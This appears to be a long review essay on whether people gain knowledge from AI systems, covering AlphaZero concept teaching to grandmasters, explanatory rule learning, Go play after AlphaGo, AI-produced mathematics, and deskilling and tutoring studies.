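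DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed in 2022 that its activations contain many concepts that chess players use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

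### Turning a plan into a vector

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates how good the position is. The search uses these numbers to play out possible continuations, and AlphaZero makes the move that leads to the best one.

A plan takes several moves, so Schut and colleagues compared lines of play instead of single positions. From one starting position, they took the line AlphaZero chose and a line that its search had explored and rejected. They assumed that the chosen line contains more of some concept at every step, such as active pieces. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the rejected one. The concept vector v is the solution to

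minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Minimising the sum pushes most of the vector's entries to zero, as a similar penalty does in a sparse autoencoder. The chosen line must also score higher than the rejected line by some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition. Suppose a layer has three activations, and subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives (2, 0, −1) after one move and (2, −1, 0) after two. If the margin is 1, the solution with the smallest sum is (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation.

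The two layers the researchers searched have 16,384 activations each, so one pair of lines leaves many possible vectors. They narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. If a plan worked by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero may have picked between them arbitrarily.

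Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't need a person to supply examples of the concept. But it assumes that one concept explains the whole line of play and that a single direction can represent that concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may combine several concepts and that their method misses any concept a direction can't represent.

Schut and colleagues chose the two layers by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counting the independent directions that the activations covered. AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions in one layer and 6,771 in the other, compared with 7,857 and 6,544 for the grandmasters' games. They take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The differences are only 5% and 3%, and the evidence is indirect because a direction in a network need not correspond to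 a concept.

### Choosing what to teach

Most vectors found this way are useless for teaching, because they represent something players already know or apply to only one position. To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used two versions of AlphaZero 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. They kept only positions where the two chose different moves.

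For each candidate vector, the researchers then collected prototypes, which are other positions where the vector ranks AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student network, choosing one that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to copy the finished version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

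Training on prototypes worked much better. After 50 passes through a small set of them, a student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, mainly because the researchers required a student that did not already know the concept.

The students trained on prototypes improved more than those trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. They therefore learned some general chess skill from the prototypes, so a higher score after studying them does not by itself show that a person or network has acquired a particular concept.

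The last filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the k main directions in human games, and again from the k main directions in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the student's test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

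The novelty score is based on what grandmasters have played, so it can miss ideas they understand but rarely use because opponents avoid the positions those ideas need. Schut and colleagues accept that their concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage, but argue that applying a known idea in a new kind of position can still be new knowledge.

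### Four grandmasters

All four players hold or have held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three rounds, and no two players had the same set. In the first round, they solved the puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and in the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third rounds and never labelled the concepts.

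In one puzzle from the first round, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5 and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, though the detour looks like a waste of time. In AlphaZero's line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and has the better game. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

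| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper prints 7 of 15 for the fourth player, but the 6-point gain it reports would fit 7 of 16. With either figure, the four players together went from 25% to nearly 50%.

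Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least about 0.32. If the score on each of the ten concepts that showed a change had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

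### Did they learn the concepts?

The players could not have succeeded in the last round by remembering moves, because the positions were new. But things other than the concepts might have helped them. They had spent hours on difficult puzzles of the same style. They had also seen a series of solutions that went against normal principles, and may have started to look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players at this level are less prone to it, since they regularly look for ideas that aren't obvious.

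A control group of other grandmasters could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's solutions to equally hard positions chosen without regard to the concepts, then solving the same final puzzles. The study included this kind of comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters. It would have been especially useful for the grandmasters because the student networks' results showed that prototypes can improve play outside the concept they represent.

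Chance also affects the individual scores. The player who solved the fewest puzzles at first gained the most, and the player who solved the most gained the least. Luck in the first round would produce this pattern even if teaching had helped everyone equally, so the table is weak evidence of who learns best from a machine.

The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret, because a puzzle counted as solved when the player's answer matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is strong enough to make this a sensible standard, but players could raise their scores either by learning to play better or by learning its style. None of the four players had to use the new ideas to win a game.

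To test whether players have learned a concept or just a general preference for odd moves, researchers could include positions that seem to fit the concept but where the natural move is best. Players who had learned only to distrust natural moves would do badly on these. Researchers could also ask players to sort unlabelled puzzles by concept, since someone who has learned what a group of puzzles has in common should recognise a new member.

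The players' comments offer some support. They described ideas as "something new" and "not natural", and one explained in detail how a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice several moves later. This shows that the player understood the plan in that position. It's less clear that anyone understood what connected it to the other puzzles for the same concept. Schut and colleagues say that the connection may not be obvious. They had to write the concept descriptions themselves, and they warn that the descriptions may be incomplete. They also drew a graph linking one concept to known ones, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. The graph helps show how the concept relates to familiar ideas, but it doesn't define the concept.

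Hewitt and colleagues call the concepts "alien, but learnable". The claim that they are alien rests on the novelty filter and the grandmasters' reactions. The scores are only weak evidence about whether the concepts are learnable.

### After the grandmaster study

AlphaZero's code and games and the players' individual answers are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole study. But Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles, so other researchers could run the teaching experiment again with more players and a control group, although they could not check how the concepts were chosen. Strong amateurs would be much easier to recruit than world champions, but they might need more than solved examples to learn from.

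A later paper, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), examined how far people's concepts differ from those of another network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. A simple classifier could recover human concepts such as control of the centre from the network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. This is consistent with the idea that strong programs develop concepts of their own, though the classifier might also have missed human concepts that the deeper layers store in a more complicated form.

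The same network has a rating of about 2750 at standard chess but plays closer to amateur level at Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. An unfamiliar concept may therefore be a shortcut that works only in the kinds of positions a network usually plays. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* points out that the AlphaZero study used only standard positions. Such a shortcut would still help standard chess players, but they would be wrong to regard it as a deeper principle of the game.

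Schut and colleagues suggest making the lessons interactive, so that a player could try her own move and see AlphaZero's reply. This resembles agentic interpretability, but without the conversation. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), models can now also justify their moves in English. These explanations could save a player from having to work out the concept from examples, but unlike a continuation from the program's search, they may sound plausible without reflecting how the model chose the move.

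### Rules that people can apply

A written rule states the idea that learners would have to find for themselves in solved puzzles. Michie's third criterion is that people who read the rule do better than people who see only the data. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested this with inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and background facts.

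Their first set of experiments concerned relations that such a program invents for itself. For example, a program could define a grandparent like this, with an invented relation called p1:

- X is a grandparent of Y if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
- p1(X, Y) holds if X is the mother or the father of Y

The invented relation p1 shortens the program, which would otherwise need a separate line for each of the four combinations of mother and father. But until someone gives p1 a good name, a reader has to work out that it means "parent". People's understanding depended both on how complex a program was and on whether it contained such unnamed relations.

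The second set compared people who learned from examples with people who read a rule written by a program called Metagol. Muggleton and colleagues found that people could not work out the relation from the examples but could apply Metagol's rule correctly. They concluded that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated. For such relations, Metagol meets Michie's criterion.

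This result is cleaner than the one in chess because the experiment compared learning from the machine's lesson with learning from the data alone. The task was also easier in one respect, because Metagol's rule combined terms that people could understand, so they had to learn a new combination rather than a new way of seeing the problem.

### When a correct rule makes people worse

A rule can be correct but too complex for people to learn from. Early programs that learned chess endings produced decision trees so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them. One later program limited each definition to seven clauses, give or take two, which was then the standard estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

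Ai and colleagues tested the effect on people with the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different. Its unfamiliar look made it harder for people to rely on what they knew about the original. Players take turns to occupy cells, and win by controlling three cells on one island or three with the same resource. Participants saw a position and chose between two highlighted moves. The taught groups also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program called MIPlain had learned.

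MIPlain's rules are easiest to follow in ordinary noughts and crosses. A pair is a line with two of a player's marks and an empty third square. For the first player, X, the rules are:

- To win at once, complete a line.
- To win on the next turn, make a move that leaves X with two pairs and O with none.
- To win a turn later than that, make a move that leaves X with one pair. O has to block it, and X can then use the second rule.

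The idea of a pair saves work because it lets a player find a winning third move by counting lines. Someone who knows only the rules can also find one, but has to imagine each of O's four possible replies and check that X can win after all of them.

Ai and colleagues conjecture in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which has two limits. A learned rule is harmful if a person has to search through too many possible rules to learn it, because the search overloads working memory. A rule brings no benefit if using it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem with less background knowledge. The rules about pairs save mental effort, but the longest is harder to learn than the others.

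People who had studied rules inside the window did significantly better on new positions than people who had learned without an explanation, and people who had studied rules outside it did significantly worse. A likely reason is that the people who did worse spent their time trying to follow the explanation instead of learning from the examples, and then remembered it incompletely.

Some of the explanations did harm even though noughts and crosses is a trivial game and the rules behind them were entirely correct. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to learn from a much larger model. Ai and colleagues conclude that only a rule that is short and easy to carry out can help. Both limits depend on the learner. A chess grandmaster sees patterns at a glance that a beginner would have to work out piece by piece, so the grandmaster's window is probably much wider for chess.

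The order of lessons may widen it further. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* keeps the two limits and adds that one sequence of lessons can be better than another if people need fewer examples. In noughts and crosses, the rule for the longest win uses the rule for making two pairs. Someone who already knows how to make two pairs has only one new step to learn, while a beginner who starts with the longest win has to learn everything at once.

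### Choosing examples for people

A teacher can still choose better examples when no short rule is available. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018) describes a method with two networks, a student and a teacher. The student first learns to name concepts from random labelled examples. The teacher then tries different examples on the student and learns to find the smallest set that makes the student name the intended concept.

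In one test, the shapes were squares or circles and varied in size, colour and whether they had a border. To teach "red", the teacher picked a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. The two had only their colour in common, so the student could rule out the other features. Two different red shapes picked at random would differ in all the other features less than a fifth of the time.

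When the researchers trained the teacher and student networks together, the pair could develop a private code, in which pictures of llamas and motorcycles might stand for "dog". Training the student first on ordinary examples prevents this, because the teacher then has to use the concepts the student already has. Schut and colleagues avoided the same problem by using a student network that learned separately from the choice of prototypes.

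People on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, guessed the concept more often from the teacher's examples than from random ones. OpenAI's account gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The participants also already knew concepts such as red, so they only had to identify which one the teacher meant, which is much easier than learning a new concept.

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) had a similar aim in *State2Explanation*, but used words. Their system explains an AI agent's moves in Connect Four and in a spacecraft-landing game, using concepts that people had defined for each game. People who received the explanations performed better. Again, they were learning when a known concept applies. The explanations also helped the agent learn faster.

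### A feature that pathologists learned to score

In cancer research, people learned to recognise a new visual feature, and patients' outcomes, rather than a model's output, showed whether it was useful. Wulczyn and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict patients' survival from microscope images of their tumours. To find out what the predictions depended on, they used another network to group small patches of tissue that looked alike. The group most closely linked to a high predicted risk contained clusters of tumour cells next to fat. People who had learned to look for this feature identified it with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

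L'Imperio and colleagues then asked two pathologists to score the feature by eye in 258 patients (*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, 2023). Patients with the feature died at roughly one and a half times the rate of those without it, after adjusting for cancer stage. The pathologists agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread.

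The pathologists could use the feature without the model, and its link to survival held in patients the model had not learned from. This doesn't prove that the original network used the feature as people describe it, because a different network produced the grouping. The study also didn't compare pathologists' predictions of survival with and without the feature. The feature may also be closer to what experts already knew than AlphaZero's ideas were, because pathologists already record how far a tumour has grown into the surrounding tissue.

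### What each design tested

| Study | Comparison | Test material | Standard for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | The same players before teaching | New positions | AlphaZero's choice |
| Muggleton and colleagues | People who saw only examples | New cases | The true relation |
| Ai and colleagues | People who learned without explanations | New positions | A winning move |
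| OpenAI | People who saw random examples | The concept itself | The concept the teacher meant |
| L'Imperio and colleagues | No untaught group | New patients | Survival |

The experiments with the best comparisons taught the simplest material. The two studies that came closest to teaching experts something new had no control group that did the same work without the lesson. A better test in pathology would teach one group the new feature, have another group review known features for the same amount of time, and compare how well each group predicts survival. A similar test in chess could use the published puzzles.

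Nearly all this work fails to test whether the learning lasts. Muggleton and Ai measure understanding by accuracy after a brief period of study, and the chess study reports no test weeks or months later. Someone may apply a rule correctly right after reading it and forget it within days. A grandmaster may find a strange move in a puzzle that calls for one, then return to natural moves under time pressure in a tournament. Professional Go players have had years to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, and *AI Finds A Way* cites research that their play has improved, but there was no control group of players assigned to go without those ideas.

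## Records of what people gain and lose when they work with AI

The research on Go players needed no volunteers, because professional games have been recorded for decades. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

### Seven decades of Go

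To judge the moves, they used KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. In each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The score is

decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the player's, the player's move scores 97%. The study covers the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from programs.

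The quality of human play in Go barely rose between 1950 and 2016. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a new sequence at move 10 scores 50 and later ones score lower. Scores had drifted down for decades, because a growing record leaves fewer openings untried, but they jumped after the programs arrived.

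The next table combines the two measures. It shows the average quality of each kind of move, in percentage points relative to ordinary moves before the programs, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as other moves. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore and that exploring improved their decisions, though they leave the causal question to later research. The table supports this idea only modestly, because new moves had been worse than other moves and only caught up with them. Each game also has at most one new move among its first 60, so new moves directly account for only about 3% of the average gain. A new move might also help by leading to positions the player handles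 better, but this analysis does not measure that.

### Reasons or memorised moves

Shin and colleagues found several signs that players' improvement went beyond memorising what the programs do. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier sequence of moves. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's choice.

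The finding on novelty held up in similar tests. New moves came earlier in the game even when they differed from KataGo's choice. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dating them just before the programs arrived so that a copied sequence would no longer count as new, and the trend hardly changed.

They conclude that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. Their tests are convincing evidence against players memorising entire openings, but weaker evidence against memorising smaller pieces. Go players study joseki, standard sequences for one corner of the board, which they can use even when the rest of the position is new. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the human joseki and then dropped some in favour of its own. Top players now study AlphaGo Zero's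 joseki, which have become the norm in competitions. A memorised corner sequence could raise a player's score at move 30 of a game unlike any other. The gain could also remain after KataGo's choices are removed, since KataGo may rate another move slightly higher.

A Go player who understands a joseki, a standard sequence of moves, should also know when stones elsewhere on the board make it a mistake. Researchers could find such positions in game records and check whether players have become better at departing from the joseki in them.

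More generally, a change in a before-and-after average doesn't show what caused it. Suppose 100 players have an average score of 94, because 80 of them score 95 and 20 score 90. The average rises to 95 if the 20 weaker players retire (selection), if everyone stays and copies a program's perfect move in one position out of six (copying), or if everyone stays and comes to understand the game slightly better (learning).

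Shin and colleagues guarded against selection by giving each player a separate baseline. This doesn't account for copying, and players who began their careers after 2017 have no earlier games for comparison. The record also has no control group.

A second study of professional Go, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2022), also found that players made better moves after a strong program became available. Their moves matched the program's suggestions more often, which would happen whether they were copying the program or learning from it. Younger players improved more, which suggests that practice with the program mattered, but they may have been improving faster anyway.

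*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) makes a better comparison, using the spread of chess computers through Western Europe in the late 1970s and 1980s, when Soviet players could not get them. Training with a computer improved players' results, especially if they had few human partners, but it prepared them less well to exploit the mistakes people typically make. The computers were much weaker than grandmasters, so the study shows the value of extra practice, not that players learned ideas new to chess.

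### Hypotheses taken from inside a model

In science, the clearest gains in human knowledge come when people look inside a model for an idea and then test it without the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an example from 2021, in which Davies and colleagues examined trained networks with attribution methods, which estimate how much each input affects the output. This guided mathematicians to a new theorem about knots.

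The network predicted a knot's signature, a whole number that comes from algebra, from measurements of the space around the knot. Attribution singled out three of the measurements, which the mathematicians combined into a quantity they called the slope. They guessed that twice the signature stays close to the slope, with a gap that the volume of the space limits. This turned out to have counterexamples, so they changed the statement and proved that

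|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol · inj⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj measures how narrow the space becomes and c is a constant. The network suggested where to look, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

In a more recent case from biology, *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a protein language model. One feature responded to a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. It also responded to a protein that a standard database had not labelled as having the pattern. The hypothesis that this protein has the pattern was correct, but it was not new to biology because the pattern was already recorded in another database.

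In January 2026, Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. A simple classifier built on those lengths also worked on a separate group of patients. This is evidence that fragment length is a sign of the disease, but not that it is a cause. Because the companies were testing their own method, a replication by another laboratory would be stronger evidence than further analysis by them.

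### Checking 722 manuscripts

In other cases, the AI delivers a result and people then have to work out what they can learn from it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and Liu notes that about half were unverified at release.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Within a day or so of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*,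 OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts.

Nobody has a reliable error rate for the rest. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool called OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and that human experts confirmed them. The tool's developers ran this test, and the 11 papers would indicate the overall error rate only if they were a random sample. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

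Experts have had time to look at only a small part of the collection. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean verification.

Even a formal check may not cover the argument people read. In September, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the 166-page paper with the computer-checked version, written in Lean, and found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

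### What mathematicians have understood

Two weeks after that proof appeared, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans", though he thought serious rewriting could make it useful. Readers had the same difficulty with some of the October manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

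Mathematicians have made much more of the manuscripts on Kaplansky's conjectures. These concern a group algebra, in which one adds and multiplies formal sums of a group's elements. If g is an element with g² = 1, and the coefficients follow arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, then

(1 + g)(1 + g) = 1 + 2g + g² = 2 + 2g = 0

One of the conjectures was that two nonzero sums can't multiply to zero in a torsion-free group, where multiplying an element by itself never gives 1 unless the element is the identity. In OpenAI's counterexample, every term in the product of two nonzero sums appears an even number of times, so the terms all cancel and the product is zero.

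S. V. Ivanov reported checking the main parts of that proof line by line. He then gave the terms plus and minus signs so that they also cancel in arithmetic based on an odd prime instead of 2. In *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic*, Mghirbi and Douglas (2026) independently found the same trick and showed that four related conjectures fail even for hyperbolic groups, where they had seemed likely to hold. They also proved that this kind of built-in cancellation cannot work with ordinary numbers if the proof keeps the estimate that makes the group torsion-free.

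People can adapt the idea and say where it stops working, which is good evidence that they have understood it. But Mghirbi and Douglas developed their paper with AI models from more than one company, so the paper does not show how much they could have done alone. They take responsibility for every claim, and a Lean version covers the main theorem.

A broader search for reusable ideas is at an earlier stage. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) catalogues the methods in 38 of the 372 families. The proofs often applied an established method in a new setting, and some rediscovered existing ideas without citing them. Xie used a lemma from one manuscript to extend a result about the size of logical circuits, but the proof is to appear in a separate paper. An AI did the initial reading for the catalogue, and nobody ran the Lean proofs for it, so it is more useful for helping mathematicians choose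 what to read than as a record of what they know.

How much people learn also depends on who explains the result. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, and nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument. By contrast, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November was released, according to Liu, as a Lean file of reportedly about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. If the file is sound, mathematicians can rely on the theorem long before they understand why it is true. In Liu's view, people who understand an AI's solution and help others understand it contribute more to human understanding than those who obtained it.

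### Credit for an enzyme system

It is hard to say what people learned from an AI without knowing which of its ideas came from people. Scientific American reports complaints from experts that two of ten mathematical results OpenAI released in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

A dispute in biology raises the same problem. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

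Even if the Copenhagen group's account is accurate, Claude could have made a connection that the group had missed. But if the group had already told Claude the central idea, the announcement would mostly have repeated what people already knew and credited it to someone else. Dated laboratory records and the full conversations could settle this by showing which claims came first and which Claude added. An experiment confirming that the enzymes work would not settle it, because the result would be the same whoever had the idea.

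### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Working with a model can also leave people worse at the task when they do it alone. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI to spot polyps. They compared the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after.

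| Period | AI in use | Examinations | With an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, so differences in those are unlikely to explain it either.

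The last row shows that even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, so something else may have changed too. The number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the records didn't capture. The best check on both explanations would have been a comparison with similar hospitals that went without the AI over the same months, but there were none.

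It is also unclear what the doctors had lost, if anything. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months seems a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to an alert and stopped searching as hard. That would harm patients just as much but might be quicker to reverse. The study didn't follow the doctors through a later period without AI, which could have shown whether they had lost skill or were searching less hard.

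### Practice with and without answers

Randomised experiments with students avoid most of these problems. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. All then took an exam without AI.

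| | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots would have looked like a great success. Pupils with GPT Base often asked for the answer, and they did not realise they had learned less. GPT Tutor avoided the harm but brought no clear gain on the exam, despite more than doubling the practice scores. Its instructions also contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from withholding answers.

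A well-designed tutor can do better than that. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active class, with the order depending on their group. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. But they took the test straight after each lesson, and the study compared two ways of teaching a lesson, whereas the Turkish pupils were practising material that a teacher had already covered.

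Adults learning a skill for work can also learn less when they use AI, as the pupils with GPT Base did. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Programmers who asked the assistant about concepts scored higher than those who let it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway.
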